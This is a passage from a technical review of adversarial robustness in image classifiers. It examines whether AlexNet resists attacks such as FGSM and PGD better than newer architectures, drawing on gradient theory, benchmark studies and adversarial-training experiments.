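The same law applies to convolutions that skip pixels, so the stride of four in AlexNet's first layer should give it no protection before training. The theorem does not cover residual connections, or the normalisation and max-pooling layers that AlexNet and many of its successors contain.

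Average pooling is an exception that favours some newer designs. According to a second theorem in the same paper, a layer that averages over *a* values reduces the typical gradient by a factor of √*a*. GoogLeNet averages over a 7 by 7 grid before its last layer, so its gradients should start out about seven times smaller than without that layer. AlexNet has no average pooling, so by this reasoning it should be easier to fool than GoogLeNet. However, DeepFool needed larger changes to fool CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, than to fool GoogLeNet.

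### Networks that take images of different sizes

For square colour images, √n is proportional to the width in pixels. NASNet takes images 331 pixels wide and AlexNet takes images 227 pixels wide, so under this law NASNet should be 1.5 times as sensitive as AlexNet. The formula that Su and colleagues fitted to their ImageNet results implies a 3.4-fold difference in distortion. If the law applies to these trained networks, image size explains a factor of 1.5, and other differences explain the remaining factor of 2.3.

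The law fails for MobileNet-0.50-160. Its smaller input images should make it 30% less sensitive than AlexNet, but Su and colleagues found it easier to attack.

Image size could matter much more in the Stevens traffic-sign study. If the EfficientNet there had 147 times as many inputs as AlexNet, which the poster does not rule out, it should have been about 12 times as sensitive. That could easily produce the reported ranking without any effect of age or optimiser. When networks need different image sizes, a tester can keep the number of values the attacker controls the same by attacking the original photograph before it is resized for each network.

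### Gradients in trained networks

Training changes the weights, so the assumptions no longer hold exactly. To test whether the law still applies after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained a convolutional network at each size, keeping the number of weights the same and spreading out the filters to cover the same part of the picture. The enlarged images contain no new information, so the task is no harder.

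The networks were about equally accurate at all four sizes, but the sum of absolute gradients grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability to PGD grew with it. A network could in principle have averaged the copied pixels and been no more sensitive than before. Ordinary training evidently did not produce this averaging, although strong enough adversarial training removed the effect of size. The group found essentially the same dependence on size in images with real detail, using about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad categories.

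In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, the group trained one architecture with different methods and strengths of regularisation. Its robustness varied widely, although only the training changed. The average gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever method was used, and the pattern was similar for FGSM, iterative attacks and DeepFool. The group also compared types of pooling, using 20 networks of each type. Average pooling made networks more robust than strides or max pooling did, but by less than the theorem predicts, and their gradients were about ten times larger after training than at the start.

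After about 50 epochs, gradients on the training images kept shrinking and no longer depended on image size, while gradients on test images grew and followed the √n law. This difference supports the idea that Rozsa and colleagues disagreed with Su and colleagues partly because Rozsa's group attacked training images.

### Robustness lost late in training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also followed networks through training on the 256-pixel images. With little or no adversarial training, the loss on test images reached its lowest point after 40 to 50 epochs and then rose steeply, while the error rate on the same images went on falling. The error rate under attack rose along with the loss. Training past the minimum therefore gained some accuracy and severely damaged robustness. (Their summary refers to the minimum of the training loss, but in their graphs the training loss keeps falling and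 it is the test loss that turns upwards.)

Loss and error can move in opposite directions because the loss depends on confidence. Suppose a network misclassifies an image and gives the correct category a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. If further training lowers that probability to 0.001, the loss triples to 6.9, but the number of errors stays the same. If the same training also corrects a few mistakes on other images, accuracy can rise while the average loss gets worse.

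This could make AlexNet look robust regardless of its design. Suppose a researcher stops training AlexNet near its minimum test loss but trains a ResNet far past that point in its own training. AlexNet would have lower accuracy and smaller gradients, the pattern that Su and colleagues reported, but the same could happen with two copies of a single architecture. Training both networks for the same number of epochs would not prevent this, because some networks fit their training data faster than others. The road-sign studies are consistent with this explanation. The Stevens AlexNet reached only 87.7% accuracy and ranked first under attack, while the Tsukuba AlexNet reached 94.3% and ranked last. This is only weak evidence, because the two studies also differed in other ways.

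However, low accuracy does not prove that training stopped early. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet for about 90 passes through ImageNet, and its accuracy may be the best the design allows. Longer training also doesn't always reduce measured robustness. In Hesse and colleagues' survey, a recipe with 600 passes slightly improved the average accuracy retained under AutoAttack, though the recipe also differed in other ways. In Gomes's experiment, a ResNet-18 trained for longer did far better under FGSM because of gradient masking. Gomes used an ε of 8/255, about 40 times the 0.08% of the pixel range that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used here, and the first-order approximation is much less reliable at that size.

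Similar losses occur under adversarial training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that on CIFAR-10, the error on attacked test images fell just after the first cut in the learning rate and rose from then on. In one case, stopping early reduced that error from 31.1% to 28.4%. The amount of data seems to matter. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that in runs on CIFAR-10, the best network appeared before epoch 90 of 400. With 20 million generated images added, the best network appeared at the end, and longer training helped.

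*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves that very wide networks achieve the best possible rate of error under attack if training stops early, at the right time. The error under attack grows without limit for the smallest-norm solution that fits every training point exactly. The proof concerns regression with infinitely wide networks, so it supports the direction of early stopping's effect but cannot give its size for AlexNet.

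### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Low accuracy might be linked to robustness for a more fundamental reason than the length of training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with variance 1 and a mean shifted very slightly towards the label.

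Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a shift of 0.03. One such feature barely helps to predict the label, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the shift is three standard deviations and the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can turn each shift of +0.03 into −0.03, and the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature takes the values +1 and −1, and a change of 0.06 is too small to turn one into the other. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

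Tsipras and colleagues proved that on this task a classifier with an error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. The limit is 19% for a classifier with 99% accuracy and 76% for one with 96%. The 19% limit arises because the strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples. A classifier with 1% error can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so it must rely on the weak features in the other four fifths. The attacker makes the remaining 95% of examples look like these cases, and the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19% of all examples. More training data would not raise the limit, since it comes from the task itself.

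Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real photographs contain something like these weak features. They call a pattern a non-robust feature if it helps predict the category of normal images but a small perturbation can reverse it. To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to another category, then labelled it with that category. Nearly every label would look wrong to a person, but networks trained on these images still classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly when the new categories were random, and 43.7% when each original category always got the same wrong label. Networks trained on the original data classified 95.3% correctly.

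A second experiment used training images that mainly contained the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced considerable robustness, so changing the data can make a network robust without changing the training method.

Ilyas and colleagues also found a way architecture could matter. They trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks designed for the ResNet-50. Architectures apparently differ in how well they pick up the same fragile patterns. If AlexNet picks up fewer of them, its design would make it both less accurate and harder to fool. Training an AlexNet on the same relabelled images would test this directly.

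Other researchers dispute parts of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which are attacks that do not use such features directly and seem to exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had accepted that such attacks exist. Differences in how easily networks are fooled would have little to do with the accuracy of their designs if those differences came from bugs.

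The main reply to Tsipras and colleagues is that the distances between real image categories are much larger than the perturbations in these experiments. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's categories.

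| Dataset | Smallest distance, test images | Smallest distance, training images | Usual ε | Training distance as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

The group excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every row the smallest distance is more than twice ε, which is enough for a robust and perfectly accurate classifier to exist. Such a classifier can assign each image to the category that contains the nearest possible image. If categories are at least 2r apart and the attacker moves an image by less than r, the image stays within r of its own category and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer cannot change. The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed has no such gap between categories,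 because its random features can take any value.

This proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. The rule requires knowing every possible image in each category, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a finite dataset do not guarantee a gap between the full categories. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 93.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD, while their most robust network had 84.5% and 48.6%. They attribute the remaining trade-off between accuracy and robustness to training methods that generalise badly. Adding dropout to the robust network raised its accuracy under attack to 52.3% without reducing its clean accuracy. Dropout did not help ordinary training in the same way. On SVHN, accuracy under PGD was 1.5% with AlexNet's dropout rate of one half and 2.7% without dropout, so dropout is unlikely to make AlexNet robust.

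A third position is that robust classifiers exist but are more complicated than accurate ones. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) gives examples in which simple classifiers can be accurate and even withstand random noise, but only a complex one can withstand an attacker. If classifying photographs is like this, an older network's simplicity would not protect it.

None of these arguments implies that an inaccurate network will be robust. The bound of 19δ is only an upper limit, and a network can be both inaccurate and fragile, as MobileNet-0.50-160 is. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradient of the loss shrinks as the probability given to wrong categories falls, so reducing ordinary errors should help against small attacks, all else being equal.

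### Depth, width and starting weights

Other theoretical work does give the architecture a role, but the predicted effect depends heavily on the assumptions. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied fully connected ReLU networks with L layers, m neurons per hidden layer, n inputs and c outputs. They bounded the average change in the output per unit of perturbation size when the perturbation is random. With He initialisation, and up to a constant factor, the bound is

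√(L³m/n) · e^(−m/L³) + √(c/n)

A smaller value means a more robust network. As the width m increases, the square root makes the first term grow at first, but the exponential eventually shrinks it to almost nothing. Increasing the width should therefore reduce robustness at first and then improve it, until it makes no further difference. Greater depth makes the bound larger. The result applies to "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values.

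Depth has the opposite effect with LeCun initialisation, an older scheme that uses half the variance. The bound is multiplied by (√2/2)^(L−2), a factor 16 times smaller for 16 layers than for 8. This advantage is limited because each ReLU layer also halves the energy of the signal, so the outputs shrink along with their sensitivity and deep networks become hard to train. Experiments on MNIST with 2 to 10 layers agreed with both predictions about depth and with the predicted rise and fall as width increases.

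These results may explain why earlier theorists disagreed about whether larger networks are more robust, but they are weak evidence about FGSM. The effects of random perturbations mostly cancel out, whereas FGSM sets every sign to increase the loss. AlexNet also predates He initialisation by three years, and training moved its weights far from their initial values if it learned useful features.

Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied the worst case instead. The Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. For random networks without bias terms, and with the input change measured by its largest pixel value, they proved that it grows as

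n · √(1 + ln L)

where L is now the number of hidden layers. The factor is n instead of √n because they scaled the first layer's weights by the width of the network instead of the number of inputs. Depth matters very little. Going from 7 hidden layers, as in AlexNet, to 49 raises the constant by 29%, compared with the sevenfold increase in sensitivity that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues predict between 32-pixel and 224-pixel images. The theorem requires extremely wide layers, though. For AlexNet's depth and image size the condition comes to tens of billions of neurons per layer, up to a constant, so no real network meets it.

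*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional ReLU networks with random weights, at any fixed depth and with no restriction on width. These networks are therefore vulnerable even before training, but the result does not show whether one design is more robust than another.

The effects of depth and width are hard to isolate in trained networks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that FGSM, PGD and a similar iterative attack succeeded more often, on average, as the number of hidden layers rose from one to five. But those networks detected computer intrusions, and Juraev and colleagues found that deeper image classifiers were harder to fool. *NERO-Net* (2026) cites evidence that making the last stage of a residual network narrower and shallower can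 improve robustness, but notes that such studies often use adversarial training, which makes it hard to tell how much the architecture contributes.

*The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives the clearest example of unequal training distorting a comparison between architectures. Researchers trained fully connected networks of different widths until they classified 99% of the training images correctly. On MNIST, stability first fell as eight-layer networks got wider, contrary to the researchers' theory. The researchers traced the fall to training time, since the narrowest networks had needed up to seven epochs and the widest only two. Once all widths had equal training, stability rose with width throughout.

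### Explanations of AlexNet's results that fit the theory

Image size is the easiest explanation to check. It could explain part of AlexNet's lead over NASNet and possibly much of the Stevens result, but not a lead over networks whose input images are the same size or smaller.

Early stopping in training could explain any extra robustness in AlexNet without assuming anything special about its layers, and it fits both the theory and the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. Testing this explanation on ImageNet would require weights saved at several points during training, for both AlexNet and a newer network. Low accuracy alone is a weaker explanation. The bound of Tsipras and colleagues allows a less accurate network to be more robust, but some other property would have to make it so.

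The argument that AlexNet's design protects it is weaker before training than after. Before training, strides give no protection and depth makes little difference in the worst case, although AlexNet's strides and shallowness had seemed likely to help. After training, the design could still matter through the patterns it tends to learn, but no theorem here predicts which patterns those are. The theory also cannot settle the effect of batch normalisation or of AlexNet's large filters, and the choice between SGD and an adaptive optimiser needs separate treatment.

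A network's robustness depends, as in DeepFool, on the correct category's lead in score divided by the size of the gradient of the difference in scores, so even a complete theory of gradients would cover only half of the comparison. Researchers could measure both parts of this ratio on the published weights of AlexNet and its successors, without training anything, to see whether AlexNet's advantage comes from smaller gradients or larger leads. They would still need to retrain the networks to find out whether the architecture or the training recipe produced that advantage.

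## Experiments that train many architectures with one recipe

If a research group trains every architecture in the same way, differences in training can't explain why one network is harder to fool than another. Few groups do this on ImageNet because it takes so much computing time. Tang and colleagues estimate that RobustART, their 2021 benchmark, would have taken about 20 years on a single graphics card.

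### 49 ImageNet architectures under ordinary training

RobustART covers 37 convolutional networks, ten transformers and two MLP-Mixers, which use neither ordinary convolutions nor attention. Tang and colleagues trained each for 100 epochs with light augmentation (random crops, mirroring and colour changes) and label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct category. They used SGD with a momentum of 0.9 for all the convolutional networks, as in AlexNet's original training. The robustness scores measure the accuracy each network retains under attack.

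The best evidence that architecture itself matters comes from two convolutional networks with almost the same size and clean accuracy. Under PGD with ε at 0.5/255, WideResNet-101-2 (2016) kept 36.6% of its correct answers and RepVGG-B3 (2021) kept 23.7%. When Tang and colleagues counted only the images that withstood every attack in their set, the scores were 9.6% and 4.1%. The 13-point gap under PGD is probably too large to be chance variation between training runs, so most of it must come from the layers or how they connect.

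The older network was harder to fool, but this pair is weak evidence about age because RepVGG, the newer network, has the more old-fashioned layout. It trains with parallel branches that merge afterwards, leaving a plain stack of 3 by 3 convolutions much like VGG's. AlexNet is also a plain stack, and if that were enough to make a network robust, RepVGG should have done better.

Training every network with the same recipe also changed their ranking by accuracy. In PyTorch's list of published weights, accuracy rises fairly steadily with the year of the design. In RobustART, the two most accurate networks, ResNeXt-101 and WideResNet-101-2, both date from 2016, and ResNet-152, from 2015, beat every version of Swin, a transformer from 2021. Some of the apparent progress in architectures since 2015 may therefore be progress in training recipes. The weaker link between age and accuracy also makes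 the effect of age easier to judge here than in surveys of published networks.

The same recipe does not suit every network equally well. Transformers and MLP-Mixers fail to train with SGD, so Tang and colleagues gave them AdamW, an adaptive optimiser, and a much smaller learning rate. Even with these changes, ViT-B/16 reached a clean accuracy of only 66.7%, compared with 75.1% when the group used a recipe developed for transformers. The common recipe also made the network somewhat harder to fool, with 22.3% of its correct answers withstanding every attack at the smallest strengths, compared with 18.7% under the transformer recipe.

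Even 18.7% is about twice WideResNet's score, and the five best networks under AutoAttack were all transformers from 2020 or 2021. AdamW probably doesn't explain their lead, since it mostly lowered a ResNet's robustness in separate trials. If anything, the newest designs did best in this experiment.

RobustART cannot test the claim about AlexNet directly, because it includes neither AlexNet nor VGG. Su and colleagues ranked AlexNet first, and the contrast that needs explaining is between designs from before 2015 and later ones. RobustART includes only the later group, and its oldest design is ResNet, from 2015.

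### Image size and filter size in RobustART

In most families, larger networks were both more accurate and more robust. EfficientNet was an exception. Its robustness under PGD with the ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each pixel and is also used by FGSM, fell from the smallest to the largest of the five versions tested. Tang and colleagues suspect the cause is input size, which grows with the network. The first three versions take images 224, 240 and 260 pixels wide.

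A further detail supports them. Under PGD with an ℓ2 limit (on the root of the summed squares of all changes) or an ℓ1 limit (on the sum of all changes), the larger EfficientNets were more robust. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' square-root law predicts a difference of this kind. If each of n gradients has a typical size of 1/√n, the three attacks raise the loss by roughly

- ε · n · (1/√n) = ε√n with an ℓ∞ limit,
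- ε · √(n · 1/n) = ε with an ℓ2 limit,
- ε · (1/√n) = ε/√n with an ℓ1 limit, ignoring a factor that grows very slowly with n.

Larger images should therefore make attacks easier under the ℓ∞ limit, no easier or harder under the ℓ2 limit, and harder under the ℓ1 limit. The observed rise under the ℓ2 limit exceeds the law's prediction, but the larger EfficientNets are also deeper and wider, which tended to help in other families.

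Tang and colleagues also studied networks drawn from three supernets. A supernet is a large network trained so that smaller networks can be cut out of it and used without further training, which makes their training about as equal as possible. The group varied one property at a time and tested 50 networks from each supernet for each property. Larger input images reduced robustness in all three supernets. Larger filters and extra layers in the last stage each increased it, while the depth of the whole network had no clear effect.

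The result on filters weakly supports the idea that AlexNet's design protects it, since its first two layers have filters of 11 by 11 and 5 by 5 pixels. But the supernets were built on MobileNetV3 and ResNet, whose designs are very different from AlexNet's, so the result may not apply to AlexNet's first layer.

### 6,466 small networks with the same skeleton

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) ran a much larger experiment in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*. They attacked every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201, a collection that other researchers had built to compare methods of automatic architecture search. (This is a different Jung from the one who led the 2021 survey of four ImageNet networks.)

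All the networks in the collection have the same outer skeleton and differ only in a small repeated cell. The cell has six connections, and each can be a 1 by 1 convolution, a 3 by 3 convolution, average pooling, a shortcut that passes its input on unchanged, or nothing. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, which produce 6,466 distinct networks. Each network was trained for 200 epochs with the same recipe, separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a miniature version of ImageNet. Jung and his co-authors then ran FGSM, PGD, Auto-PGD and Square Attack at several values of ε.

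The 408 networks with exactly two 3 by 3 convolutions in the cell and no 1 by 1 convolutions all have the same number of parameters, yet their accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over all attacks and values of ε, ranged from 20% to 41%. The most robust of them tended to place the two convolutions one after the other. A single convolution leading straight from the cell's input to its output seemed to make a network more fragile.

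Part of this twofold range may reflect differences in clean accuracy, because the scores are robust accuracies and a badly connected cell can also classify ordinary images poorly. The lowest and highest of 408 values will also lie far apart even if most networks are similar. Still, neither parameter count nor training recipe can explain the spread.

Jung and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of network pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Rankings under one attack at different values of ε agreed better than rankings under different attacks, so how far clean accuracy predicts robustness depends on the attack. Their trials of automatic search also illustrate this. They used search algorithms to look for the best network by clean accuracy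 or by accuracy under FGSM, then attacked the networks they found with ε at 1/255. The table gives the averages for one algorithm, local search, on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Auto-PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the collection, for each column separately | 94.7% | 69.2% | 58.9% | 54.0% | 73.6% |
| Chosen for clean accuracy | 94.7% | 64.0% | 41.2% | 18.7% | 69.6% |
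| Chosen for accuracy under FGSM | 93.9% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 23.2% | 69.5% |

A network chosen for clean accuracy comes within about five points of the best possible score under FGSM and Square Attack, but 35 points short under Auto-PGD. Choosing by FGSM instead costs less than a point of clean accuracy and recovers only four or five of those 35 points. Both methods of choosing miss whatever makes a network withstand the strong attack. (The network that scores 54.0% may have a much lower clean accuracy than the others, or gradients that mislead Auto-PGD, which ran here only with the ordinary loss.)

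Under FGSM, a network that ranked high on one dataset tended to rank high on the others. Under the stronger attacks, the correlation between datasets was close to zero or even negative, which is a more serious problem for any general claim about architecture. At a large ε, this could be because nearly every network scores close to zero, so the rankings mostly reflect noise. Otherwise, it would mean that an architecture can be relatively robust on one kind of image and relatively fragile on another, which might help explain why small studies of AlexNet on digits, road signs and photographs disagree.

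Jung and colleagues also used the collection to test the gradient theory on thousands of networks. They measured the overall size of the gradients of each network's output scores. Ranking the networks by this measure matched their robustness ranking well under FGSM and under the other attacks at small ε, but not at larger ε, especially under Auto-PGD. One would expect this if the linear approximation behind the theory only holds close to the original image.

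None of this tests the effect of age, because the collection dates from 2020 and all its networks are built from the same five parts. No combination of those parts produces AlexNet, which has 11 by 11 filters. The experiment shows that architecture alone can make a large difference to robustness, but not whether the changes designers made between 2012 and 2022 raised or lowered it.

### How adversarial training works

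Networks trained without adversarial examples have so little robustness that comparisons between them often depend on a few percentage points, or on an attack that fails. Adversarial training raises all the scores, which makes differences between architectures easier to measure. However, the scores then show how well an architecture can learn to resist attacks when trained to do so, rather than how robust it is after ordinary training.

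Where ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images, adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause:

minimise over θ the average of [ max J(θ, x + η, y) over all η with |ηᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with an attack. For each batch, they hold the weights fixed, run a few steps of PGD against the current network, and update the weights using the altered images. As the network improves, later attacks must exploit new weaknesses.

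Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs another, so training with two attack steps takes about three times as much computation per epoch as ordinary training. Using a single FGSM step takes less computation, but it sometimes causes catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist only that single-step attack.

*RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that fast adversarial training failed completely after a minor change to a ResNet-50, which shrank its first-layer filters from 7 by 7 to 5 by 5 pixels. The new network classified 59.6% of clean ImageNet images correctly, slightly more than the original, but only 0.09% under PGD with ε at 4/255, compared with 30.4% for the original. A low score after fast adversarial training may therefore only mean that the training broke down.

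### VGG and its successors on CIFAR-10

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) ran the adversarial-training experiment that includes the oldest architecture, reported in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, all with AdamW, the same augmentation, and PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. They then tested each network with the same kind of attack and with attacks not used in training, which limited the ℓ2 or ℓ1 size of the change to the image. The last column of the table counts an image only if the network classified it correctly under all the attacks.

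| Network | Year of design | Clean | AutoAttack (ℓ∞) | PGD (ℓ2) | PGD (ℓ1) | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 2014 | 84.3% | 41.7% | 26.8% | 31.5% | 25.3% |
| ResNet | 2015 | 87.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| DenseNet | 2016 | 83.2% | 44.0% | 22.6% | 21.9% | 19.5% |
| WideResNet | 2016 | 89.5% | 44.1% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| ResNeXt | 2016 | 87.1% | 42.7% | 15.1% | 13.6% | 12.2% |
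| Vision transformer | 2020 | 78.8% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| Swin | 2021 | 80.4% | 41.3% | 26.6% | 30.5% | 25.0% |
| PVTv2 (transformer) | 2021 | 76.0% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% |

VGG is the oldest convolutional network in these experiments and the closest relative of AlexNet. It has the lowest accuracy of the convolutional networks under AutoAttack, the attack most relevant to FGSM, about four points below ResNet, but the highest under the ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Its deficit under AutoAttack is smaller after adjusting for clean accuracy. VGG retains 49% of its correct answers, the same as WideResNet and ResNeXt, while ResNet retains 52%.

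The table shows no steady trend with age. ResNet and its relatives from 2015 and 2016 are the most robust to the ℓ∞ attack, and some of the newest networks are the most robust to the others. The networks also range from about 1 million parameters for this DenseNet to 56 million for the WideResNet, because the group found that forcing them to the same size made training collapse.

Liu and colleagues argue that the transformers resist unfamiliar attacks because more of their weights are close to zero. They support this with a mathematical bound, but their own experiment suggests that the weights explain at most a small part of the resistance. Adding a penalty that pushed a ResNet's weights towards zero raised its score under all attacks by about two points, but it had trailed some transformers by 10 to 20 points.

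The size of a transformer's image patches made more difference. With patches of 4 by 4 pixels, PVTv2 scored 38.2% under AutoAttack and 33.5% under all attacks. With single-pixel patches, it scored 46.6% and 21.1%, fairly close to ResNet's pattern. AlexNet's first layer also reduces the image fourfold in each direction, so how coarsely a network first samples its image could matter more than its age. However, CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a four-pixel step loses far more of them than of an ImageNet photograph.

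### ImageNet, with a fast recipe

Peng and colleagues trained about 20 existing architectures on ImageNet with the same fast adversarial-training recipe, which used 15 epochs and a single FGSM step per batch. The table lists networks with roughly 20 to 30 million parameters, attacked with ten steps of PGD at 4/255.

| Network | Year of design | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 56.1% | 30.4% |
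| ResNeXt-50 | 2016 | 57.3% | 33.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2016 | 59.8% | 35.4% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 2019 | 55.9% | 33.3% |
| RegNetY-3.2GF | 2020 | 59.2% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 2021 | 57.6% | 33.5% |
| Swin-T | 2021 | 38.8% | 18.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 2022 | 21.4% | 10.5% |
| RobArch-S | 2023 | 62.3% | 39.9% |

The convolutional designs from 2016 to 2021 are within about two points of each other, with no trend. ResNet-50 is a little behind them. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T are far below the rest. Both normally train with AdamW and very small learning rates, and Peng and colleagues suggest that they failed because the shared recipe did not match this.

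The group designed RobArch-S by training more than 150 models on ImageNet to find out which changes to a ResNet-50 helped under adversarial training, then combining the best ones without increasing the size. With a slower and more thorough form of adversarial training, the same for both networks, RobArch-S scored 44.1% under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 scored 35.0%. This shows that architecture can add nine points. It is less relevant to age, because the group selected the design for robustness, while ordinary designers between 2012 and 2022 were mostly selecting for clean accuracy.

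### The same networks with a better recipe

ConvNeXt-T's last place was due more to the recipe than to the network. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained ConvNeXt-T with a two-step attack and compared it with ViT-S, a small vision transformer. They started with a basic recipe of 50 epochs from random weights, then improved it in stages. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255.

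| Recipe, each stage added to the last | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.8% | 5.3 points |
| Start from a network with ordinary training | 41.6% | 39.1% | 2.5 points |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 39.2% | 7.3 points |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 44.0% | 4.6 points |

ConvNeXt-T is ahead with all four recipes, but its largest lead is almost three times its smallest. The full set of improvements raised each network's score by about 12 points, which is more than the gap between the two architectures at any stage. ConvNeXt-T scored 10.5% with Peng and colleagues' recipe and 48.6% with the best recipe here, even though the second figure comes from AutoAttack, a harder test than the ten steps of PGD used for the first.

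Training every network with the same recipe removes differences in training as a confounder, but it can introduce a serious new one, because each recipe was tuned on the networks of its period. A recipe that suits ResNet makes newer networks look fragile, and one that suits ConvNeXt may handicap older networks.

It is therefore unclear how much of ConvNeXt's advantage over older designs comes from its architecture. Singh and colleagues list a ResNet-50 that another group trained for 100 epochs with one attack step, and it scored 35.5% under AutoAttack. ConvNeXt-T beat that score by less than two points with Singh and colleagues' basic recipe, and by 13 points, at 48.6%, with their full recipe. Their comparison includes no ResNet-50 trained with the full recipe, so some of the 13-point gap comes from the pretraining, augmentation and longer schedule. However, a third group's ConvNeXt-T reached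 44.4% with 110 epochs, one attack step and only light augmentation. That suggests the newer design has a real advantage of several points, though this third recipe also differed from the ResNet-50's in other ways.

The transformers have no such advantage. One group trained both the 35.5% ResNet-50 and a ViT-S, an architecture five years newer, for the same number of epochs with the same number of attack steps. The ViT-S reached 36.6%, about one point higher.

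In Singh and colleagues' 2023 comparison, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 56.3%, achieved by the larger ConvNeXt-B after they replaced its first layer with a stack of three convolutions. Its clean accuracy was 75.2%. A Swin-B from another group reached 56.2%, so with good recipes a convolutional network and a transformer had almost the same accuracy under attack. At 8/255, the best score was 33.2%, compared with 19.7% for a ResNet-50.

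### Changes in the ranking after adversarial training

Adversarial training reverses the main pattern in Su and colleagues' survey of ordinary networks, where AlexNet and the VGGs took much larger distortions to fool than the most accurate networks did. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, more accurate networks were generally more robust. Some of this relationship is guaranteed, because robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. But the more accurate networks also tended to keep a larger share of their correct answers under attack, with ResNet-50 keeping 54%, DenseNet-161 59% and RobArch-S 64%.

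Adversarial training also changes how the transformers rank. In RobustART, they were more robust to AutoAttack than the convolutional networks after ordinary training. After adversarial training, they were about as robust as ResNet-50 on ImageNet and mostly less robust than the ResNet family on CIFAR-10, as long as the attack had the same ℓ∞ limit as in training.

Small networks designed for phones remain easy to fool when trained with the same recipe as other networks. MobileNetV2 kept only 21.9% accuracy under attack in Peng and colleagues' test, and attacks on published networks had also fooled MobileNets unusually often. Larger ResNets are still harder to fool than smaller ones, with accuracy under PGD rising from 24.6% for 18 layers to 35.9% for 152.

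Larger EfficientNets were easier to fool than smaller ones after ordinary training but harder to fool after fast adversarial training, when the larger B5 retained 60% of its correct answers and the small B0 retained 55%. Singh and colleagues similarly found that enlarging the test images from 224 to 256 pixels, with nothing else changed, raised a ConvNeXt-B's accuracy under attack from 56.1% to 57.3%, although the attacker then had about 30% more values to change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10 that strong adversarial training removes the penalty for larger images, and these results extend that finding to ImageNet. But at a perturbation size of 8/255, enlarging the images to 320 pixels lowered accuracy from 30.4% to 27.9%.

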